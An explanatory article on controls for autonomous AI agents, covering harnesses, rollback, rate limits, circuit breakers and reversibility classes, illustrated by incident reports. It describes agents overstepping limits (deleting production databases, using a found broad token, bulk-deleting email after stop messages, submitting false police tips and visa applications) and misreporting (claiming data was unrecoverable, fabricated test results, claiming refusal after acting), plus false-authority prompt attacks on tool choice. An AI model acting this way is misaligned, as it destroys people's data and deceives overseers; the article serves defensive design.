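# Rollback, transactions, rate limits and circuit breakers for autonomous AI agents

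## Agents, their tools and the controls that limit them

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs and services such as a database, a payment provider or an email account. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records. In doing this work, agents delete files, move money and send messages, often faster than a person can watch. Since agents make mistakes, the people who run them need ways to limit the damage. Transactions and rollback undo an agent's changes, rate limits cap how much it does in a given time, and circuit breakers stop it when it behaves erratically.

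A customer-service agent at an online shop might issue about 30 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each, or roughly $1,200 an hour. For each refund, the agent updates the order in the shop's own database, calls a payment provider to send the money back, and emails the customer. The shop can reverse the database change itself, but the payment and the email are external effects, which are changes in a system or in the world that the operator (the organisation running the agent) cannot reverse alone.

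### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the tools.

In the refund agent's loop, the harness first sends the model a customer's complaint and a list of the available tools with the arguments each accepts. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as the refund tool with an order number and an amount of $40. The harness calls the payment provider and adds the provider's response to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may request another tool. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling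 the Codex agent loop*, describes the same loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex and notes that the model could request hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

Engineers use the word "harness" loosely. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, proposes a definition with four parts: the loop, the interface to the tools, the management of what the model reads, and at least one control mechanism. A mechanism counts as a control only if it works regardless of what the model does. A cap on the number of tool calls meets this condition, but a line in a log does not because it changes nothing.

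The loop also explains why controls belong in the harness. When a model asks for a refund, no money moves until the harness, which holds the shop's credentials for the payment provider, acts on the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, argues that a halt can work at this point because the harness is conventional software, so revoking a credential or cutting a connection stops it whatever the model produces. This is also a good point to inspect a call. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) places its transaction system where the harness dispatches a tool call, because the tool, arguments and destination are settled by then but nothing has happened yet. The payment provider and the database can also refuse a refund, so enforcement is not limited to the harness. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) claims that enforcement is possible only at the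 boundary between the model's decision and the event, which is too strong if that boundary means the operator's harness alone.

A control in the harness limits only the calls that pass through it. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operator's software usually receives a record of those calls only after they have finished. Bolin mentions a related gap in Codex, whose sandbox restricts file and network access for the command-line tool that Codex supplies but not for tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. If the refund agent had a command line and a copy of the payment credential, it could reach the payment provider from the command line, and a cap on the refund tool would not apply to that payment.

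### How agents differ from ordinary software

A conventional refund program follows steps that a programmer wrote and tested, whereas an agent picks each step after reading the result of the last one. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) notes that repeated runs of the same task can vary substantially. If the payment provider rejects a refund because the customer's card has expired, the conventional program returns the error its programmer planned for. The agent may issue store credit, split the amount or try another card on file, and the shop may well have tested none of these actions.

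Agents also tend to carry on after an error. In the experiments of *AgentLTL* (2026), a harness blocked tool calls that broke procedural rules and sent the model a warning. Models seldom repeated the blocked call on the next turn, doing so in about 4% of cases for rules about a call's arguments, the worst category, and in under 1.1% for rules about the order and number of calls. But this measure counts only repeats of the same call, so an agent that reached the same end with a different tool would count as having complied. Perez worries about such workarounds, because an agent's program that is cut off from one tool may retry, substitute another or route the task through a different channel.

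Agents also act quickly and with little supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use of the company's models up to early 2026. The longest 0.1% of its coding agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. Experienced users let the agent run without any manual approval in more than 40% of sessions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from a wider range of customers, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

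Those last figures are less reassuring than they may seem, because Claude itself made the classifications and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a developer can usually revert a bad edit. Even 0.8% of a million actions is 8,000. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the refund agent does that 30 times an hour.

The easiest limit for an operator to set is an instruction in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts, such as "never refund more than $100 without a manager's approval". This makes a large refund less likely but does not prevent one, because the rest of the model's input also affects what it does. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested three models on 200 tasks designed to lead them to choose a tool outside their role. One task told an analytics agent that the chief financial officer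 wanted the access controls overridden for an urgent $5,000 refund. On tasks like this one, which claim false authority, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a forbidden tool 96% of the time with no guidance and 22% of the time when the prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. Across all the tasks, the three models chose forbidden tools in 4% to 37% of cases despite the list. When software outside the model hid those tools from it, the rate was zero.

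The percentages should not be generalized far, because Uppala tested small or older models on adversarial tasks, in a set-up that forced them to call a tool even when refusal was the right answer. The zero result, however, follows from the design, so it would hold for any model, provided the filter works.

Agents can also break rules without an adversary. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) gave eight models executable tools for jobs such as managing portfolios and setting wages. The models broke a protected rule in 8.5% to 40.6% of the actions they executed. When they had only a performance target and nobody asked for a breach, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. None of the eight models exceeded a cap on the size of a portfolio position when a user asked them to, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when given only a target for returns. A test that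 only asked agents to break the cap would have missed this failure. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-5.4, and later models may well do better.

*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a case closer to the refund agent and suggests that the models' judgement was simply unreliable. Small models worked through queues of requests to delete files, remove software packages or pay refunds, some of which exceeded an approval limit. After a model had correctly handled one exception, such as a large refund that a manager had approved, it became more likely to let through a similar item that nobody had approved. In the most affected of 13 models, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%; in the least affected, it fell by 0.3 points. The models had to infer each item's status from its record. The task prompt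 did not state the rule, so they were not disobeying an instruction.

An instruction can also be lost during compaction, when the harness replaces a conversation that has grown too long for the model to read with a shorter version. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists the loss of the user's constraints during compaction among the ways a harness can fail. A $100 limit in the harness's code still applies even if the shorter version omits it.

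### Transactions, rollback, rate limits and circuit breakers

A transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or none do. Its changes become permanent when it commits, and until then a rollback can discard them and restore the earlier state. Rollback can undo only one of the refund agent's three steps, the order update in the database. It can't reverse a payment that the provider has completed or an email that has reached the customer's inbox. For those steps, the shop can at best attempt compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing the fact that it happened. Sun and colleagues account for this limit in their definition of a transaction for agents, which commits only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system rolls back the transaction's effects or compensates for them.

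A rate limit caps how many actions, or how much value, may pass per unit of time. It limits how much an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Suppose a fault causes the refund agent to pay a refund every ten seconds, and a supervisor checks after an hour. Without a limit, the agent will have paid 360 refunds totaling $14,400. With a cap of 60 refunds an hour, twice the usual number, the loss is $2,400 if the refunds are of average size. The cap works without any diagnosis of the fault, but it also doesn't distinguish bad refunds from good ones, so it allows up to 60 bad refunds every hour the fault continues.

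A circuit breaker is a mechanism outside the model that blocks further actions once a measured signal crosses a threshold. For the shop, the signal might be the share of refunds that go to orders that already have a refund on record. A breaker can stop a runaway agent, one that keeps acting in a harmful or useless way and does not stop by itself, whereas a rate limit would only slow it. However, the breaker can respond to a fault only if the fault changes the chosen signal.

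### Stopping is not undoing

Stopping an agent and undoing its work are separate operations, and neither accomplishes the other. If a circuit breaker trips after an agent has issued 60 mistaken refunds, it prevents further refunds, but customers still have the $2,400 and 60 confirmation emails. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent, from the model and its connections to tools down to the processors and the power supply. Perez observes that a halt at any of them leaves sent messages, completed payments and changed records untouched, and calls this the "blind spot of stop".

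A halt may also come too late for actions already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks. In all five that let a person approve an action beforehand, one action was held for approval while another from the same step went ahead. If the second action sent an email, a later rejection could not recall it.

The opposite mistake, undoing the agent's actions without stopping it, can make matters worse. Suppose the operator sees the 60 bad refunds and restores the database from a copy saved an hour earlier, but leaves the agent running. The database now shows 60 open complaints with no refund on record, and the agent may pay them all again, which would take the loss to $4,800. The operator has to halt the agent first, then check with the payment provider which refunds went out, and only then repair the database.

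Some designs use rollback to help an agent continue its task. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent has a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong, so that it can try a better route. This is sensible for an agent stuck on a programming task, but it does not stop the agent from acting.

The effect of a rollback also depends on which state it restores. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, meaning the information it has accumulated, from the state of the outside world. Software can always restore the context to an earlier point, but it can reverse changes in the world only partly, depending on the action. Deleting the last ten turns of the refund agent's conversation removes its record of a payment without reversing the payment, so the agent may become more likely to pay again.

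Research also has the least to offer on reversing agents' effects in the world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. That count combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and undoing a completed payment or deletion, and the last was rarer still.

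## Incidents in which the controls were missing or failed

After the incidents below, several operators had to find out how much of an agent's work they could reverse. The incidents date from July 2025 to October 2026, and most involve deleted data. These selected cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because the press reports dramatic losses and nobody has counted the tasks that agents with the same permissions completed without harm. Many of the details come from the people who lost data or the companies that supplied the tools, and both have an interest in where the blame falls.

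### Replit, July 2025

Replit's platform lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-industry community SaaStr, had spent nine days building a web app with the agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company article saying that the app and its database ran on Replit. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) puts the loss at data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

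The freeze was an instruction to the model and did not change the agent's access to the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the live production database and that this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. That separation was the missing control, and with it the same commands would have reached only a development copy.

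The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Vanlightly, in a blog post on agents' errors, recounts that Lemkin ran Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back. Replit's introductory documentation, quoted in The Stack, described the feature, which returns an app and its database to an earlier checkpoint. (Strictly, this is a restore, because it returns data to an earlier saved copy after the changes have become permanent.) If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand.

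An agent's statement about what is recoverable is therefore a poor basis for a decision. This agent had reportedly also fabricated test results and data, according to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Its explanation of the deletion calls for similar caution. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as writing that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error in judgment. A model generates such text afterwards, in reply to a question that already assumes fault, so it is weak evidence of what led to the commands. The record of the commands and the permissions behind them is more useful.

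### OpenClaw, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran an agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini and messaged it from a phone. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. In the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that this had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction to wait.

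The agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot of the conversation shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what was going on, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she ended the agent's processes there. Dataconomy reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails in total.

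Dataconomy also says the agent ignored an explicit instruction to wait for confirmation. According to Yue, that instruction was no longer in the text the model was reading, so the model could not have ignored it. The stop messages, if they reached the agent at all, came through the same chat as its tasks. They could work only if the harness delivered them promptly and the model then complied, whereas ending the processes required neither.

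The agent also had more permissions than its task needed. Yue had asked for suggestions, which require only read access to her mail, but the agent could run commands on the computer and delete messages. With a read-only credential, the mail service would have rejected every deletion, and the lost instruction would have done no harm. This would have been less convenient for Yue, who would have had to grant a second permission before the agent could carry out any suggestion she approved.

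It is unclear how many of the emails Yue recovered. One of the agent's comments referred to moving messages to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to retrieve them. If so, Gmail's default setting limited the damage, which the agent's own controls had failed to do.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On April 24, 2026, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, had the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working on a routine task in a test environment. A test environment is a copy of a system, kept separate from the one customers use.

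A credential mismatch blocked the agent's work, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. It used a token, a credential for sending commands to Railway's servers, that it had found in a file on the machine. The volume held the production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X the next day, describes a single call that took nine seconds and deleted the database and the volume's backups. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked.

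Two controls outside the model could have prevented this. The first was a narrower token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident and lists the company's token types, which range from access to a customer's whole account to access to a single environment of a single project. The token on the machine was the broadest type. If it had covered only the test environment, Railway would have refused the call. Crane blames Railway for this, and TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports his claim that Railway's command-line tokens carry "blanket permissions" across all environments. Abdelwahab replies that the right scope existed but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious.

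The second control was delayed deletion. When a person deleted a volume through Railway's website, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the person could cancel in that time. The older API that the agent called had no delay. Crane was writing about the loss a day later, so a 48-hour delay would have given him time to cancel the deletion. Railway has since extended the delay to every deletion made through the API, and to the backups.

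Crane proposed a third control, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Crane's examples were typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would add little protection, because an agent that can send a volume's identifier can usually send its name too. Approval by text message is a real barrier if the agent cannot read the phone's messages.

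A limit inside Cursor might not have applied, because the agent sent its request from the command line with a credential it had found, much like the hypothetical refund agent that reaches the payment provider without using the refund tool. Abdelwahab recommends that agents instead use Railway's own server for AI tools, which offers a fixed set of operations and short-lived credentials. This narrows what an agent can do, but an agent can still apply a permitted operation to the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

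Reports of the recovery differ mainly because they describe different days. TechRepublic reported that, after more than 30 hours without a definitive answer from Railway, PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup and its customers faced significant gaps. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) gives the later statements. On April 26, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data, and he said that its chief executive, Jake Cooper, got it restored within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Cooper confirmed the 30-minute figure on April 29. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) says "apparently in full". Crane and Railway agree that the recovery succeeded, but the explicit claim that it was complete comes from Railway.

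Railway restored the data from disaster backups that it keeps at another site in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. The agent's call had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so PocketOS, like the customer in the Replit case, had reason to think its data was gone when it was not. The restoration took half an hour, so most of the outage passed before the two chief executives were in contact. Restoring the database did not undo the disruption to the rental companies, which had worked for hours without their reservations.

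A month before PocketOS lost its production data and backups, the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) described a similar loss at the education site DataTalks.Club. Anthropic's agent Claude Code was carrying out a server migration for the site's founder, Alexey Grigorev, when it deleted the production systems and their backups through Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. Backups protect against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot delete them. The OECD's AI-generated summary attributes the damage partly to a lack of manual review and backup validation.

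### The Swedish television edit, October 2026

In October 2026 the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from November 22 to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet, citing anonymous sources, reported that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased the season.

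TV4's account changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesperson first cited a technical fault, and the channel said it was not aware of any AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said the case did not involve an AI agent acting independently, which left open whether a person had been using one. Later that afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found that "the human factor" at Mastiff was to blame, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

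The claim that an agent was involved therefore rests on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and the broadcaster denies it but has kept the details of its investigation private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. That article's first sentence states the agent's role as fact, which the evidence does not support. No one has published the alleged agent's permissions or task.

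TV4 accepts that Mastiff's backup system failed, which matters regardless of who deleted the files. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can remake the season by editing it again. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* quotes Aftonbladet's estimate of several hundred days of lost work. A working backup on a system that the server's users could not alter would have limited the loss to editing done since the last backup. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* makes much the same point.

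### Claude's submissions to outside websites, 2026

The operator or its provider could in principle copy the data in the previous cases, but a copy would not have helped with the actions described in a report that Anthropic published in October 2026. According to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted fabricated information about an unsolved murder through an American police website while carrying out test tasks in July. The Insider adds that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete and false visa applications through a US State Department website.

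The tip to the police and the applications to the State Department are external effects, so Anthropic could not undo them by resetting its test environment. It could compensate by asking the recipients to disregard the submissions, but an officer might already have spent time on the tip. The model could evidently reach live websites during a test, so the missing control was a barrier between the test and the outside world. When a task requires real submissions, the operator can use staging, which means holding an action back until someone or something has checked the whole task.

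### Which controls would have limited each loss

A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS's database, because a single call deleted the volume. In the OpenClaw incident, a cap of 20 deleted emails an hour would have limited the loss to about a tenth of the reported total, provided Yue reached her computer within the hour.

A cap on deletions has to count files rather than commands. TechRadar mentions a case in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a developer's personal project in 103 seconds. A single command can delete a whole folder, so a limit on commands might not have prevented any of the loss. A limit on files deleted would have caught the problem early, if the software enforcing it could count the files before they were deleted.

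Circuit breakers have a similar problem when the first harmful action is the worst. In the PocketOS case, a breaker that counted deletions would have tripped only after the database was deleted. To trip in time, it would have needed an earlier signal, such as the agent using a token that nobody had given it for the task.

The table applies this reasoning to each main case. Its entries are judgements based on the reported events, since nobody has rerun the incidents with the controls in place.

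| Incident | Controls that would have limited the loss | Controls that would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Separate credentials for production; a restore, which worked | The instruction to freeze changes; a rate limit on commands, since a few can empty a database |
| OpenClaw | Read-only access to mail; a cap or circuit breaker that counts deleted emails; a halt that acts on the agent's processes | The instruction to wait; stop messages in the chat |
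| PocketOS | A token for the test environment only; delayed deletion; approval through a channel closed to the agent | A rate limit; a circuit breaker that counts deletions; backups that the same call removes |
| Television edit (cause disputed) | A working backup on a separate system | Any halt after the deletion |
| False murder tip | No access to live websites during tests; staging of submissions | A restore; a rate limit, since one submission did the harm |
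| 20 false visa applications | The same barriers as for the tip; a rate limit, which would have reduced the number | A restore |

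## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Restores recovered the databases in the Replit and PocketOS incidents, but a restore could not have undone the false murder tip. An operator choosing controls before an incident therefore has to sort the agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Database engineers faced the same task long before language models existed.

### Gray's three classes

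Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) divides the actions inside a transaction into three classes. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need not be undone if the transaction fails. Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to a database, can be undone and must be if the transaction fails. Real actions cannot be undone; Gray's examples are operating a cash dispenser and moving an airplane's wings.

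For a protected action, the system logs the old and new values so it can restore the old one. For a real action, it logs only the planned action and performs it once the transaction commits. Gray illustrates the limits of a log with the myth of Theseus, who followed a string back out of the Labyrinth but could not use it to revive the Minotaur.

Gray also counts the commit as a real action. If a payroll system underpays someone and the transaction commits, the employer can only run another transaction that pays the difference. So a database change is protected only until its transaction commits.

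The scheme is harder to apply when several organisations are involved. Gray describes a travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels. Each company regards its booking as a finished transaction, so the travel agent cannot abort it and has to request a cancellation. Gray suggests that every such step should record the name of the transaction that would compensate for it. Where no automatic compensation exists, the system can at least ask a person for help. An AI agent that uses other companies' services likewise cannot abort transactions those companies regard as finished and has to request cancellations.

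### Five classes for agents

A working scheme for agents needs five classes:

- **Read-only:** the action changes nothing.
- **Reversible:** the operator can restore the earlier state exactly.
- **Reversible at a cost:** a further action can offset the first but leaves a fee, a delay or some other trace.
- **Can be held back:** the action is final once it happens, but the rest of the task does not need its result, so the harness can delay it until someone has checked the task.
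- **Irreversible:** the action is final and cannot wait, either because the task needs its result or because the system that carries it out offers no delay.

The last two classes split Gray's real actions. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which cannot delay an offer because it has to send one before it can learn how the other side responds. An action's class can also depend on the system. At the time of the PocketOS incident, deleting a volume through Railway's website belonged in the fourth class because of the 48-hour delay, whereas deleting it through the older API belonged in the fifth.

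Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a similar scale and apply it to 536 tools. Their scale has a class for actions that are hard to recover from, where recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, but none for actions that the harness can hold back. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they label 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and the figures count tools, not how often agents call them.

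Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the existing copy of its data.

### The refund agent's actions

The table sorts six actions the refund agent might take. The time windows depend on the shop's settings and its payment provider's terms.

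| Action | Class | Means of undoing | Window | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order | Read-only | None needed | None | The order's details in the agent's context |
| Edit a draft reply | Reversible | Return to the saved version | While the shop keeps that version and nobody has sent the draft | Nothing, unless a colleague has edited the draft since |
| Update a database row | Reversible | Rollback before commit; writing the old value back afterwards | Until commit for rollback; then as long as the shop keeps the old value | Anything that people or programs did because of the wrong value |
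| Issue a refund | Reversible at a cost | Cancel it if the provider allows; otherwise ask the customer to repay | Minutes to days for cancellation; no fixed limit for asking | Fees and staff time; the whole amount if the customer refuses |
| Send an email | Can be held back | Delete it before release; send a correction afterwards | Until the harness releases it | The reader's knowledge of the first message |
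| Purge a customer record, including its backups | Irreversible | None | None | Permanent loss of the record |

The refund is the hardest of these to place. The shop can return an overcharge by itself, but it needs the customer's cooperation to recover an excessive refund. Under Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, a completed refund would be hard to recover from. The table lists it as reversible at a cost because the loss on each refund is limited to its amount plus the cost of handling it, and a budget can cap the total.

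The purge could move to a safer class if the shop's software marked the record as deleted and erased it a week later. The harness or a person could then cancel the purge during that week.

A tool's name is often not enough to classify an action, because the class can depend on the arguments the agent supplies. A tool that runs database commands, for example, can read one row or delete a whole table. Waghmare and Sufi start from the tool's broadest possible effect and lower the class only for narrowly defined safe forms. They do not accept a command as read-only just because it begins with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading, since such a command can call a function that changes data. Their software treats any call it does not recognise as irreversible.

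Whether an action can be undone also depends on the surrounding software. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. The set-ups differed in other ways, so the browser alone may not explain the result. Still, an agent that closes a tab cannot assume that someone can recover the draft.

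### Hard cases

**Disclosure.** Suppose the agent pastes a database password into a public support page. The shop can delete the page and change the password. An outsider would want the password for the access it gives, so changing it is a good remedy if nobody has used it yet, but it does not retrieve data that someone has already copied. If the agent had posted a customer's home address, the shop could not change the address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the message.

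Even reading can disclose information. If an agent opens a web page whose address includes a customer's details, the site's owner receives those details. Waghmare and Sufi's software can catch this by tracking the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the software treats every call that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks to see when the session rule would have required approval. It would have done so before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks for which they could identify that action. A simpler rule, which distinguished only reading from writing, would have done so in 18. The other 11 were caught because the session rule treats web reading as a possible leak. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the session rule would have triggered 1,904 approval requests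 and the simpler rule 1,895, so the finer classes caught more attacks but did not reduce the number of requests.

**Reliance.** Suppose an agent lists a $400 coat at $40, and 25 customers order it before an employee corrects the price. Correcting the database takes a second, but the shop must still either honour the orders and lose $9,000 in revenue or cancel them and disappoint the customers. Trofimov and Novikov use the term "phantom compensation" for this pattern, in which the operator withdraws an action but somebody else's reaction to it remains. The reaction happened outside the operator's systems, so no log of the agent's actions contains it. Their remedy is preventive, which here would mean checking a new price before customers can see it.

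Some actions become irreversible later, even if the agent does nothing more. A deleted file, for example, can be recovered from the trash only until a person or a scheduled process empties it. An operator should treat a deletion as reversible only if this recovery window is longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake and act on it. A 48-hour window is long enough for an operator who checks the agent's work every hour, but a weekly check would often come too late. The window also offers little protection if the agent has permission to empty the trash.

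**Dispute windows.** A customer who pays by card may be able to reverse the payment through the bank. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) notes that US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card transactions. The money a shop receives may therefore not be final until the dispute window closes. The shop can't use a dispute to recover a mistaken refund, because the right to dispute belongs to the cardholder. The cardholder can't count on a reversal either, because someone else decides the dispute. A person whose own agent bought the wrong item probably has a weaker case than a fraud victim, because they authorised the agent to pay.

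Actions that are easy to undo one at a time can be too numerous to undo before the old data expires. Suppose an agent changes the status of 5,000 orders, and the shop keeps each old value for a week. Employees and other programs have been working with the orders since, so a clerk has to check each one before restoring it. At a minute per order, this takes about 83 hours. One clerk working 40 hours that week would finish 2,400 orders, and the old values for the other 2,600 would expire.

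Restoring everything at once would be faster but could destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files that a second writer had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the second writer's edit in all eight cases. A merge, which compares the saved, agent-edited and current versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two writers had changed different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

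Whether an action can be undone depends on how much time has passed, who has seen or used the result, and who controls the system that holds it. A fixed label for each tool can't capture all of this. The operator's classification should at least record the deadline for undoing each action and whose permission that requires, and the harness should treat the action as irreversible after the deadline.

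### Labels that tools declare

Many tools come with labels of their own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which developers offer through programs called servers. Model Context Protocol's *mcp_types*, a reference page for the standard's Python library, defines four optional hints that a server can attach to a tool:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default |
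|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive updates, not just additions | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities | True |

None of these hints indicates whether an action can be undone. A developer could accurately label an email tool non-destructive because it adds a message and overwrites nothing, even though a sent email usually can't be recalled. Overwriting a document counts as destructive even if a version history makes it easy to reverse. Purging a record is idempotent because a second purge removes nothing more, but this makes it safe to retry, not reversible.

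Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into their five classes to measure how much this matters. The results differed from their draft labels for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, the hints would have let the agent proceed where the draft labels required approval, and for 41 they would have required approval unnecessarily. Trofimov and Novikov examined the hints on 98,291 tools and also found them too coarse to express the information a harness needs, such as whether a compensating action exists.

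*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no hints. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none.

An untrusted server's labels are a poor reason to skip a check, because the server's developer writes them and the protocol does not verify them. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledge in a blog post that a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. The protocol's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, so a label can only reduce the checks that a cautious harness runs. A label can also become false by accident, when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the label. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that applications check a tool's description against its code before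 they expose the tool to a model.

Most agent software also ignores the warning labels. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how 41 open-source agent applications and development kits handle a tool call. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive made no difference to whether the software asked a person before running it.

Yao and colleagues also paired each of these 41 programs with a sample of destructive tools. Under default settings, 74.9% of the pairs ran the tool without enforced approval. If every program asked for approval before using any tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%, consisting of destructive tools wrongly labelled as safe. Including destructive tools that the automated search missed raises this estimate to at least 10.6%. The change would also add many needless approval requests. For tools that the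 search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the program asked for approval would rise from 19.9% to 82.4%.

An operator can trust labels on servers it runs, provided it keeps the labels up to date. For other servers, it has to classify the tools itself and store its classifications in the harness.

### How well models judge irreversibility

An agent may have hundreds of tools, so an operator might ask a language model to classify them. Yao and colleagues used two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, to identify destructive tools from their source code. The models agreed on 89% of the tools, and Claude Opus 5.5 decided the rest. Two people then labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers. Their labels matched the models' on 51 of the 56 tools they were sure about. In the other five cases, the models erred on the side of caution, calling an action destructive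 when the people considered it reversible or harmless.

Waghmare and Sufi got much less agreement on their finer scale. Sufi reviewed a sample of their draft labels, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft. Of the others, 67 were more cautious and six were less cautious. AI had helped to produce both sets, so the comparison does not measure accuracy. Some of the disagreement came from unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. In at least one case, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it overlooked an option that lets the tool write a file.

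Those models had time to study the tools and no task to finish, whereas an agent in the middle of a job has to judge its own next step. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes a user who asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check that the seat was available before cancelling the original flight. Some agents in the benchmark took an irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused the task. A reviewer who read only the agent's final message would believe nothing had happened, so the harness has to classify and check the actual tool calls.

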